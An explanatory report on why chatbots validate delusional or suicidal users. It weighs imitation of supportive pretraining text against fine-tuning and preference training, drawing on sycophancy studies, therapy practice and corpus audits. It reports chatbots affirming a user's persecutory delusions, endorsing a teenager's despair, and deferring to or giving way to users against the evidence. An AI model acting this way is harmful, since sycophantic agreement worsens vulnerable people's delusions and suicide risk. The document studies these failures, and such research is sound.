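# Supportive and therapeutic conversation styles learned in pretraining as a source of chatbot validation

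## The explanation and the terms it needs

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting text. Its developer has trained the model further to answer people's messages. Some people confide in chatbots while they are delusional or suicidal, and in several conversations now before the courts, the replies affirmed the delusion or the despair. The imitation explanation is that chatbots validate vulnerable users because they copy supportive styles found in pretraining text, the enormous body of writing from which a model first learns language. That text includes peer-support forums, self-help books, therapy dialogues and a great deal of fiction. Rival accounts attribute the validation to what developers do to the model after pretraining.

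Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that videos on his YouTube profile show the chatbot telling him he isn't mentally ill, affirming that people are conspiring against him and saying he has a divine purpose. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

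Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August (Los Angeles Times, *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*, 2025). They allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* that when he told ChatGPT "life is meaningless", it replied that the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

Families were still fighting OpenAI in a San Francisco courtroom at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. OpenAI's statement on the Connecticut suit did not address its merits. Soelberg's mother's estate alleges that OpenAI deliberately engineered GPT-4o, the version available at the time, to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was working as designed when it validated their son. If the model instead learned its supportive manner from pretraining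 text, OpenAI's failing would be that it did not train the manner out, which is a different charge.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this for GPT-4o, because the company has not published the model's training data or intermediate versions. Researchers instead study open models whose developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three families of these models. The largest model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, so applying the findings to ChatGPT is an extrapolation.

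### How a model comes to answer

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Suppose the text includes a forum thread where someone writes that they haven't slept since the divorce, and the next poster replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful." Training adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply slightly more probable after that post. It does the same for a curt reply further down the thread, and nobody labels either reply as good.

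Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has helped build several open models, gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush and went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. To get replies from a base model, researchers format the prompt so that a reply is the most likely continuation. Yang and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer layout, while Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, began each line with "User" or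 "Assistant".

Mid-training is a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected mix of text. In recent models this mix often includes instruction-and-answer data, such as a school maths question followed by a worked solution. Mid-training blurs the distinction the dispute depends on, because a model can finish pretraining, and so count as a base model, after reading a good deal of text that looks like an assistant's answers. Huang and Cai found that in OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, giving way to the user rises sharply when instruction-and-answer data are introduced.

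All training after the base model is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on requests paired with example answers to copy. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on different text. One of Lambert's illustrations would serve as a training example. A user writes "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking", and Lambert offers two answers, a blunt one that tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and a warmer one that first calls the panic a normal reaction. The model learns to produce whichever answer the developer puts in the training set.

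Preference training makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that people or a reward model prefer. Its data are comparisons in which, for example, a rater reads both replies to the panicking presenter and marks the warm one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Lambert stresses that preference training, unlike fine-tuning, judges a response as a whole and also shows the model which responses to avoid.

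Preference data need not come from human judgments. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), OLMo 3's developers generated 125,000 pairs for part of its preference data by assuming that an answer from Qwen3-32B is better than one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. If pairs like these make a model more agreeable, the direct cause is not raters' liking for flattery.

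Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and RLHF is one form of it. Recent training recipes add another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Typically, the model attempts a maths problem and earns a reward when its final answer matches the stored correct one. Although this training doesn't involve comforting people, Yang and colleagues measured the largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 percentage points, at this stage. A training stage can evidently change behaviour that its data don't cover.

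### Four behaviours under one word

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user more than the evidence or the user's interest warrants. These behaviours may well have separate causes. A user might believe, for example, that the neighbours have hidden a camera in the smoke detector.

Emotional validation is telling a person that their feelings are understandable, whether or not their beliefs are true. If a user believes a neighbour has hidden a camera in their home, a chatbot can say "Feeling watched in your own home must be exhausting, no wonder you're on edge" and then question whether the camera exists. Framing acceptance is answering within the user's assumptions without questioning them. The reply "Which of the neighbours could have got hold of a key?" expresses no warmth and never states that there is a camera, but it assumes there is one.

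The difference matters in practice. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of 16-turn conversations in which the same invented person showed the same growing distress, once with a delusional belief and once without. In the conversations with the delusion, three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B) confirmed it to some degree in 53 to 61% of turns, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in under 5%. The more of the user's premises a model had accepted during the conversation, the more often it failed to steer the user towards help. Emotional validation did not predict this failure.

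That second result is less certain than it looks. Human annotators agreed well on whether a reply confirmed a delusion (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether it validated an emotion (0.40), and a noisy measure can hide a modest effect. If the result holds, a corpus full of phrases like "that sounds so hard" explains the tone of the harmful conversations but not why the chatbot accepted the delusional premise, which the imitation explanation also has to account for.

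Deference is moving an answer toward a view or claim that the user has stated. Asked neutrally whether smoke detectors tend to contain cameras, the chatbot answers no; asked by someone who adds "I'm fairly sure mine does", it answers "Yes, that's quite possible." Only the comparison reveals the deference, since the second reply on its own could be an honest mistake. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, build their test on this. They put a multiple-choice question to a model with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and read off how far the model's own answer leads B in log-probability each time:

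push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The answer flips to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. The number of flipped answers therefore depends on both the push from the user's claim and the model's original lead. Two models that respond equally strongly to the user's claim can have very different flip rates if their original leads differ.

Capitulation is dropping an answer already given because the user objects. For example, a chatbot says that an ordinary smoke detector has no camera, the user writes "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the chatbot replies, "You're right, I'm sorry, I shouldn't have ruled it out." Models also drop answers when the user hasn't objected, so measuring capitulation requires a control. Huang and Cai plant a verdict in the conversation (that it was wrong, say, to bake peanuts into cookies for a friend with a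 deadly nut allergy) and compare how often the model drops it after an objection and after an idle remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model dropped the planted verdict after the idle remark with a probability of 0.46. Without that control, dropping nearly half of all verdicts would look like capitulation.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference is present in every base model they tested and that capitulation mostly arises in post-training, so "sycophancy comes from pretraining" can be true of one behaviour and false of another. They tested models on multiple-choice questions, while Huang and Cai used moral verdicts and factual claims. None of these involve a person in distress, so applying either result to emotional validation or framing acceptance requires further argument.

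### The imitation explanation in four premises

Spelled out, the imitation explanation needs all of the following to be true:

1. Supportive text is plentiful in the corpus.
2. The model learns the style of that text.
3. A message from a distressed person calls that style up.
4. Post-training does not remove it.

The claim about the corpus depends less on the number of supportive replies than on their share of all replies to people in distress. The web also holds curt, mocking and sceptical replies, and a next-token predictor learns those too. Researchers can count that share only in an open corpus. They can't do so for Tülu 3, one of the three families that Yang and colleagues followed, because it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not public.

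Models almost certainly pick up style. It is unclear whether they pick up only the sympathetic phrasing or also the habit of taking the poster's story at face value. That habit matters because of the results from Aquilina and colleagues.

A despairing message does not automatically elicit the supportive style. A base model given only the message may well continue it in the poster's voice, because nothing in the text indicates that a reply comes next. Adding a chat layout fixes this, but a layout containing the word "Assistant" resembles a help-desk chat or a film robot's dialogue at least as much as a bereavement forum, so the model may reply in one of those styles instead.

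Lambert's "elicitation" view offers some support for the claim that the style survives post-training. On this view, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. But Lambert expects this to hold only for lighter post-training recipes, now that developers spend far more computation on the later stages. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also challenge the claim. Both models hardly ever confirm a delusion, though they presumably learned from much the same web as the models that failed. Either their developers filtered the text or post-training can remove the behaviour, and the premise survives only in the weaker form that post-training leaves the style in place unless somebody sets out to remove it.

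### The rivals, and what each expects of a base model

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning examples teach the behaviour. If the answers in the training set are consistently warm and accommodating, the model copies them, whatever was in the forums it saw in pretraining. Yang and colleagues take a similar position, but they attribute the behaviour to both fine-tuning and pretraining. They estimate that a model sees between 7 and 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training, depending on the model family.

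The other rival explanation, and the more common one, is that human preferences reward the behaviour. People like hearing that they are right, so raters score agreeable answers higher, and the chatbot is trained to maximise a reward model built from those ratings. The best-known evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found in 2023 that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a public example. Yang and colleagues object that this explanation tends to shift responsibility onto users' tastes and away from developers' decisions about data.

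A base model is where the three accounts separate. Suppose a researcher gives one a distressed message in a layout that invites a reply.

If the imitation explanation is right, the base model's replies should already validate users and accept their framing about as often as the finished chatbot's do. The rate should also depend on the prompt, and be higher when the prompt looks like a support forum than when it looks like a clinic's notes. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the cause, the base model's replies should be as mixed as replies on the web, a consistent tendency should appear at the SFT checkpoint, and two chatbots fine-tuned from the same base on different examples should have different tendencies. If the preference explanation is right, the base model's replies should also be mixed, but the consistent tendency should appear one stage later, when the model is trained on comparisons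 between replies.

The evidence from real base models is less clear than this. Yao and colleagues cite studies that variously trace sycophancy to pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training, and they attribute part of the disagreement to how each study measured it. Instruction data in mid-training is another difficulty. A base model that validates users might have learned to do so from assistant-style answers its developers mixed in, which would support a version of the fine-tuning account even though the training is called pretraining.

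The rival explanations also overlap. Frontier chatbots wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning examples in the open recipes, and those chatbots had already been through preference training. A warm example answer may therefore reflect the preferences of raters who worked on another company's model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. As a first check, they scored a Stanford collection of human preferences for sycophantic content. It scored lower than the fine-tuning and preference data of all three families.

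## Supportive therapy styles and the clinical handling of psychosis and suicide risk

On the imitation explanation, chatbots learn to validate partly from therapy dialogues and peer-support writing. But neither therapists nor peer supporters learn to agree with whatever a distressed person believes. The psychologist Carl Rogers accepted his clients as people, which did not require agreeing with their beliefs. The psychologist Marsha Linehan taught therapists to find the valid part of a reaction and validate only that. A chatbot that copied either of them faithfully would not have affirmed to Stein-Erik Soelberg that people were conspiring against him. The imitation explanation is therefore incomplete unless models either copy the tone of these therapies without their restraint or learn from amateurs who never had that restraint.

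### Rogers and acceptance of the person

Rogers developed client-centred therapy from the 1940s onwards and later extended it, as the person-centred approach, to settings like teaching and family life. He assumed that people already have the resources to understand and change themselves, and that they will use them in the right climate. Brodley's *Client-Centered Therapy* quotes his 1986 summary of the three conditions that make up this climate. Congruence means that the therapist is genuine and puts up no professional front. Unconditional positive regard is an accepting, non-judgemental attitude toward whatever the client is at that moment. Empathy means sensing accurately what the client feels and means, and conveying that understanding.

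None of this requires the therapist to endorse the client's beliefs. A therapist can prize a man who thinks his phone is bugged without having an opinion on whether it is. False agreement would even violate congruence, since a therapist who privately doubts the bug and says "yes, they're listening" is not being genuine. Brodley also lists among the approach's assumptions that people basically want to perceive realistically and to pursue the truth of their situation.

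The typical person-centred reply restates, summarises or guesses at what the client has expressed. According to Brodley, the therapist implicitly asks "is this what you mean?" with every such reply, and the client can say no. Macmillan's *Humanistic Therapies*, part of a psychology textbook, reproduces a session in which someone important has told a client that they are no good. Rogers answers that this "just really knocks the props out from under you". He acknowledges how much the remark hurt without addressing whether it is true. When the client insists on not caring, Rogers doesn't accept this and suggests that some part of the client does care, "because some part of you weeps over it".

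Brodley describes a strongly non-directive therapy, in which the client is the expert on himself and the therapist uses techniques from other therapies only when the client asks for them or the need emerges between them. She makes an exception for clients whose illness distorts their relation to reality, who may need quite different forms of interaction. She therefore does not prescribe reflecting a delusion back session after session.

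Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966, long before language models existed. The program's best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and put the words into a stored template, so a user who said their boyfriend had made them come was told "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapist because such a therapist can plausibly know almost nothing about the world. A pronoun-swapping rule will turn "My neighbours are watching me" into "Your neighbours are watching you", which leaves out the question that Brodley thinks essential. She holds that reflection counts as client-centred therapy only when it expresses the therapist's real attitudes, so by her standard ELIZA reproduced only the form of the therapy.

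### Validation in dialectical behaviour therapy

Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for chronically suicidal people. According to the 2025 paper *First do no harm*, it grew out of unsuccessful attempts in the 1970s to treat them using behavioural principles. Clients felt that the constant focus on change invalidated them, and they often left. But Linehan had been a psychiatric inpatient herself, and in her memoir she judged the staff's compassion and attempts to understand her insufficient. She thought their efforts to help had reinforced her suicidal behaviour. This is one person's reading of her own case, but it gives a clinical reason to worry about a purely comforting listener, even one that never agrees with anything false.

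DBT therefore combines acceptance with pressure to change, and validation is the acceptance half. In a 1997 chapter, Linehan described six levels of validation, which start with attentive listening and accurate reflection, move on to explaining how a reaction makes sense given the person's history or present circumstances, and end with treating the person as an equal who can take honesty. In *Validating current context*, Swales and Heard describe how the therapist and client work out together which aspects of a single action are valid and which aren't. Walking out of a job after an argument, for instance, might be a valid way to calm down that afternoon but invalid because the person still needs to pay the rent.

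The same separation works for beliefs. In a sample dialogue from NHS Scotland, a man called Bill is angry because a friend didn't phone as agreed, and he has concluded that the friend no longer likes him. The therapist says she can see why he felt let down, and that "anyone would if they thought their friend had snubbed them". Then she asks how he knew that the friend had done it deliberately. Her "if" avoids confirming that the friend snubbed him. Bill's anger follows from what he thought, so she can fully validate the anger and still question the thought.

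The reply that Adam Raine's parents attribute to ChatGPT lacks this separation because it validates his conclusion that life is meaningless. A DBT therapist could validate a 16-year-old's exhaustion or loneliness without agreeing that life has no meaning.

### Peer support

Peer support is help from people who have been through something similar, such as psychosis, bereavement or addiction. Shery Mead, who shaped much of the American practice, and her colleagues defined it in 2001 as giving and receiving help based on respect, shared responsibility and agreement about what is helpful. A therapist mostly keeps quiet about their own life, but a peer supporter helps mainly by talking about theirs, for example by saying, "I was sure my family were in on it too, and this is what got me through that winter." This expresses solidarity and also shows that the speaker no longer holds the belief.

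Hearing Voices groups, where people who hear voices meet to talk about them, are the hardest case for the claim that support doesn't mean agreement. Members may explain their voices however they like, as illness, trauma, spirits or telepathy, and the group doesn't correct them. It accepts that the voices are a real experience, but it doesn't adopt anyone's explanation, and could hardly do so when one member may blame childhood trauma and another spirits. In a one-to-one conversation, no other member is there with a different explanation, so tolerance is easier to mistake for agreement.

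### What clinicians do with a delusion

Clinicians call agreeing with a patient's delusion "colluding" with it. *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* notes that psychiatrists know disputing a delusion is unlikely to win the patient's immediate agreement. Many have avoided the subject altogether for fear of colluding. In recordings of ordinary outpatient appointments, researchers found that patients tried to talk about their beliefs and psychiatrists evaded the subject. Many clinicians also fear that an empathic reply will make the delusion worse, according to *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, and some respond by explaining to the patient that the belief is a symptom.

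Zangrilli and colleagues recorded five psychiatrists on acute wards in first meetings with 14 of their patients. The clinical review *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* summarises the results. Most often the psychiatrists asked what the patient believed and on what evidence ("What makes you believe this is so?"). They also asked how the belief made the patient feel and what the patient had done about it. Less often they challenged the patient's logic or offered another explanation, such as coincidence, which tended to make the patient defensive. Fourteen conversations can't show which kind of question helps in the long run, but they do suggest that psychiatrists should offer other explanations gently.

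Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis (CBTp) is a course of treatment built on this kind of questioning. Before the 1990s, many clinicians shared the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's view that delusions are beyond the reach of reason, so they feared that working on them directly would make matters worse. Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015), in *Does Cognitive Behavior Therapy for psychosis (CBTp) show a sustainable effect*, explain that this view weakened because population surveys pointed to a continuum between ordinary and psychotic experiences, which meant ordinary reasoning might play a part in delusions too. The CBTp therapist helps the patient connect thoughts, feelings and actions with symptoms, and then re-examine the beliefs involved, including the delusion. *Quality statement 2* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for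 England, specifies that the therapy should follow a manual and include at least 16 planned one-to-one sessions.

### How well the therapy works

Trials report the benefit as a standardised mean difference, where a positive value favours the therapy:

d = difference between the two groups' average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Mehl and colleagues pooled 19 randomised trials that had measured delusions specifically. At the end of treatment, CBTp beat usual care by d = 0.27 (13 trials, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.47). If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of treated patients do better than the average patient under usual care (50% would mean no effect). After an average of 47 weeks the difference was 0.16 (interval −0.03 to 0.35), so the benefit may have disappeared. The 0.16 is a corrected figure from a *Corrigendum* by Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2019). They thank Professor Laws,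 a co-author of two sceptical reviews of the therapy, for pointing out their errors, which included a wrong effect size for one large trial.

CBTp had no significant advantage over other psychological treatments at the end of therapy (d = 0.16 in eight trials) or later (d = −0.04 in five). In three of those eight trials the other treatment was supportive therapy or counselling, which Mehl and colleagues describe as listening, reflecting, empathising and summarising. This is close to the style that chatbots would be copying if the imitation explanation is right. When trained people used it, it was not detectably worse at reducing delusions than therapy that examines them. This fits the simulated conversations of Aquilina and colleagues, where emotional validation didn't predict a chatbot's failures. However, eight small trials can miss a real difference, and nearly all the patients in the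 three trials were also taking medication, which a chatbot user may not be.

The dispute over cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis (CBTp) predates the correction. Thomas (2015), in *What's really wrong with cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis?*, reports that one meta-analysis found no evidence of benefit in "well-conducted" trials and another found only a small effect, while three more, with different rules for including trials, reached more favorable conclusions. He objects that trials usually score patients on broad scales of psychotic symptoms, although the therapy mainly aims to reduce the distress and disruption that symptoms cause. He also argues that CBTp covers such varied methods that researchers can't tell from a trial which one worked. The 2015 meta-analysis partly meets the objection about measurement because it used delusion scales, and it still found a modest effect.

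Guideline writers disagree about the same evidence. NICE's *Psychosis and schizophrenia in adults* (2014), still in force in March 2025, recommends the therapy for everyone with schizophrenia. Jauhar and colleagues point out that this recommendation rests on the same meta-analyses as the 2009 edition. Taylor and Perera, in *NICE CG178 Psychosis and Schizophrenia in Adults*, object that NICE changed its advice without updating the clinical evidence, and now presents psychological treatment and antipsychotic medication in parallel. *NICE v SIGN on psychosis and schizophrenia* replies to their charge of bias and asks how the English and Scottish guideline bodies could reach such different conclusions from the same evidence.

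In the February 2026 trial *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues offered 94 patients with persistent delusions either a place on a waiting list or 25 sessions on handling emotions, sleep and self-esteem. The therapy works on the presumed causes of a delusion rather than testing the belief. Treated patients slept better (d = 0.49) and worried less (d = 0.52). The estimated effect on delusions also favoured the therapy (d = 0.45), but the interval ran from 0.36 in favour of the waiting list to 1.26 in favour of the therapy. The trial was too small to show whether easing distress changes the belief.

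### Asking about suicide

Clinicians ask about suicide in plain words. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked, although people often worry that the question plants the idea.

After asking about suicide, clinicians in England used to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. In *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, NHS England asks them to stop relying on prediction, because suicidal thoughts can change quickly, and to work from an understanding of the person's situation. The guidance covers all mental health practitioners in community and inpatient settings, according to the National Suicide Prevention Alliance's summary, also titled *Staying safe from suicide*. In the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych*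 (2025), Jeya Balakrishna, who contributed to the guidance, calls the old tick-box assessments ineffective and outdated.

One figure behind the change is that clinicians had judged 80% of the patients who died by suicide to be at low risk when they last saw them, according to *Staying safe from suicide*, a digest for family doctors from the training company NB Medical. A figure this high can arise without gross incompetence, even when the risk categories carry some information. Suppose clinicians put 9,000 of 10,000 patients in the low category, and 1 in 1,000 of them dies by suicide, against 2 in 1,000 of the rest. The low category then accounts for nine of the eleven deaths, although its patients are half as likely to die by suicide as the rest.

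The guidance replaces the categories with three parts. Safety assessment begins with engaging the person and listening. Formulation is a shared account of why this person is in danger now and what would make things better or worse. Safety management includes a personal safety plan, which usually lists the person's warning signs, things that have helped before, people they can contact, professional and crisis services, and steps to make their surroundings safer. Much of this depends on involving other people, which a purely supportive conversation can fail to do even when it is kind.

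It also poses a problem for the person-centred approach. Brodley writes that the approach's premises cannot justify directiveness, even when it might help in a particular case. A model that imitated her perfectly would never confirm a delusion, but it might wait for a suicidal user to ask for help.

### One message, three replies

Suppose a man writes that he has hardly slept for four days because his neighbours are signalling to him with their headlights.

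A thin supportive reply might read: "That sounds terrifying, and I'm so sorry you're going through it. Anyone would lose sleep with neighbours signalling at their window. Trust your instincts, and do whatever you need to do to feel safe." The first sentence validates his fear without endorsing the belief. The second states the belief as fact, which is framing acceptance, and "trust your instincts" gives him a reason to hold it more firmly. The last clause could also encourage him to act against the neighbours.

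A person-centred therapist might reply: "You've hardly slept, and when the headlights cross your window it seems to you that they're meant for you. That sounds frightening, and lonely too. Have I understood you?" The words "it seems to you" present the belief as the client's own, and the reply makes it neither stronger nor weaker. If he asks whether the therapist sees the signals too, congruence requires the therapist to answer honestly. But the therapist doesn't ask how he knows the headlights are meant for him, or take any step towards getting him to a doctor.

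A clinician might say, "Four days with hardly any sleep would put anyone on edge, and I can see why you'd be frightened if you thought those lights were aimed at you. What about them seems like a signal to you? Could some of them have been people parking? What have you felt like doing about it? When people are this worn out and scared, they sometimes think about suicide. Have you? I'd like you to see a doctor today, and to have someone you trust with you until then." In practice the clinician would spread these questions over several minutes. The word "if" acknowledges the fear without endorsing the belief, the question about the signal invites the person to examine the evidence, and the question about parking offers an alternative without insisting on it. The questions also work if the neighbours really are flashing their lights, which the clinician can't yet know.

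In writing, the thin reply and the start of the clinical one look much alike, since both are warm and say that anyone would feel this way. A reader might well rate them equally for empathy.

### Therapists and chatbots on the same script

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, put two scripted scenarios to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. In one, a user is caught between a partner and disapproving families. In the other, a user describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. Each script had five or six messages, which stayed the same whatever the reply. The therapists typed their answers as if texting a real person. Two raters coded every reply for therapeutic techniques, and the therapists then critiqued transcripts from three of the chatbots, ChatGPT, Pi and Replika,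 without knowing which was which.

The first two columns of figures are average counts per interaction. The other two divide those counts by the average total length of the replies, which was 393 words for a therapist and 1,415 for a chatbot.

| Technique | Therapists | Chatbots | Therapists, per 1,000 words | Chatbots, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the person to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
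| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Every difference in the raw counts is statistically significant except the one for sympathy. Length explains part of the pattern, since a reply three or four times as long has room for more of everything. After an adjustment for length, which is rough because the raters coded whole messages, only reassurance remains more common among the chatbots. Their excess of comfort therefore depends partly on whether the counts are adjusted for length. The therapists ask far more questions with or without the adjustment, and clinicians rely on questions to explore a belief.

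Neither scenario involved psychosis, so the study doesn't show how often the chatbots accepted a delusion. It does include a milder case of a chatbot accepting the user's framing. When told about the row with the partner, Pi wrote that it was unfortunate "your girlfriend reacted with anger and threats". One therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend because the chatbot had heard only one side. Many therapists praised the chatbots' validation and empathy in the same transcripts, and one compared Replika's eagerness to give advice with that of an intern still in training.

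The chatbots were the versions available on 1 May 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the counts are for models now several generations old. The text format also removed the facial expressions and tone of voice that therapists depend on. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, notes that no trial had yet directly compared patients' outcomes under AI and human therapy. He adds that effective therapy also works through tension, misunderstanding and repair between therapist and client, which a script with fixed messages does not allow.

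The therapists had found the chatbots too directive about the relationship and preferred to ask questions themselves. In the suicidal scenario, the therapists became blunt, asking about intent, plans and past attempts and telling the person what to do next, while the chatbots became tentative. The therapists found Pi's "please don't do that" unhelpful. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. Gemini gave it immediately, and Claude and the Character.ai bot gave theirs two messages after the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

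## How people reply to distress in writing, and how chatbots do

Most people who reply to distress in writing are strangers on the web, and few are therapists. If the imitation explanation is right, chatbots learned their style of reply mainly from these strangers.

### Supportive text in open corpora

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it trains its models on, so its corpora are the best place to look for supportive conversation in pretraining data. The main pretraining mix in *Olmo 3* (2025) holds about 6 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) traces over 95% of the previous generation's roughly 3.9 trillion tokens to the web and most of the rest to code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias, none of which is specific to peer support, self-help or therapy.

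They are absent because of how developers choose sources. Olmo 3's developers considered a source for the first stage only if it had enough tokens to matter among trillions, and they think valuable but small sources belong in mid-training. A collection of counselling transcripts would be far too small for the first stage. Supportive writing probably reaches a model like this as pages scattered through the crawl, such as a forum thread, a charity's advice on grief or an extract from a self-help book.

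Reddit, a site made up of topic forums, was once a separate source of pretraining text. *OLMo* (2024) lists 80 billion tokens from Reddit and 2,180 billion from Common Crawl in a corpus called Dolma. OLMo 2 reused five parts of Dolma but not the Reddit part, so any Reddit text in its training data came from the general crawl. The average Reddit document in Dolma is about 210 tokens, closer to the length of a single post or comment than a whole thread. If a corpus stores a reply apart from the post it answers, a model can learn how replies sound but not which posts call for them.

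No corpus audit appears to report what share of pretraining text is peer support, self-help or therapy. *Organize the Web* (2025) comes closest, using a tool to sort a 200-billion-token web corpus by topic and format. But its topics are broad (one is science and technology), and it leaves finer divisions to future work.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) found 1.3 million Reddit posts from 2012 to 2022 that named exactly one of six conditions, such as depression or ADHD. Even if Dolma held all of them, they would make up about 0.35% of its 377 million Reddit documents. The share of writing about distress could be several times higher, because the count omits replies and posts that express distress without naming a condition. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since one ten-thousandth of Olmo 3's Common Crawl portion is about 450 million tokens,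 or several thousand novels.

### How strangers answer

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test of whether chatbots protect a user's self-image more than the situation warrants. The researchers took 3,027 personal questions, each with a human answer, from earlier studies that compared advice from people and chatbots. They used software to group the questions by topic and kept the groups about romance, emotional fatigue, isolation, existential worries and identity. The human answers, which give one measure of how strangers respond to everyday troubles, came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists.

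GPT-4o then read each question and answer and judged whether the answer showed a given behaviour, using written definitions and examples. As a check, three people labelled 150 examples for each behaviour, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time.

By this measure, 22% of the human answers offered emotional validation and 20% used hedged, indirect language. People mostly gave advice without offering comfort. Someone who felt that everything their boyfriend said was a lie got the reply "End it." One answer to a married woman with a baby, who wanted more confidence in making friends, only recommended a mother-and-baby group.

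People did not reliably take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that, among human answers that clearly judged something the user had done, 39% endorsed it.

Framing acceptance is the exception, since people answered within the user's assumptions 60% of the time. Most everyday questions rest on assumptions that nobody needs to dispute. A person who asks how to make friends, for example, presumably wants some. But framing acceptance also went with failure in Aquilina and colleagues' simulated delusional conversations. A model could learn this habit of accepting the user's framing from ordinary advice, without reading a support forum.

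People often reply to posts asking for emotional support by talking about themselves. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such posts from Reddit and the top-rated reply of at least 100 words to each. In 68% of the replies, the writer shared something personal, often a similar experience, as peer supporters do. The sample is selective, because curt or cruel comments are rarely that long or rated that highly, but a web crawler may still collect them.

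Much less is known about replies to suicidal or delusional posts. In the Reddit count, 792,623 posts named depression and only 31,206 named schizophrenia. *RedditESS* (2025), a dataset of support exchanges from communities with over 2 million users, covers post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety, stress and general mental health, but has no category for psychosis. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) gathered threads in which self-described mental-health professionals had commented, including 1,092 threads from r/SuicideWatch, a subreddit for people thinking about suicide, and 16,061 from r/relationship_advice. Nobody seems to have counted how often people who reply to a delusional post dispute the belief, mock it or agree with it.

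On forums about "gang stalking", people who believe that organised groups are following them confirm one another's accounts, so a crawl that includes such a forum collects replies that accept a persecutory belief outright. Elsewhere, moderators can delete a comment that feeds a delusion, and later crawls will miss it. A model is trained on the comments that remain after moderation, which may be kinder or, in some communities, more credulous than what people first wrote.

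### The same questions put to chatbots

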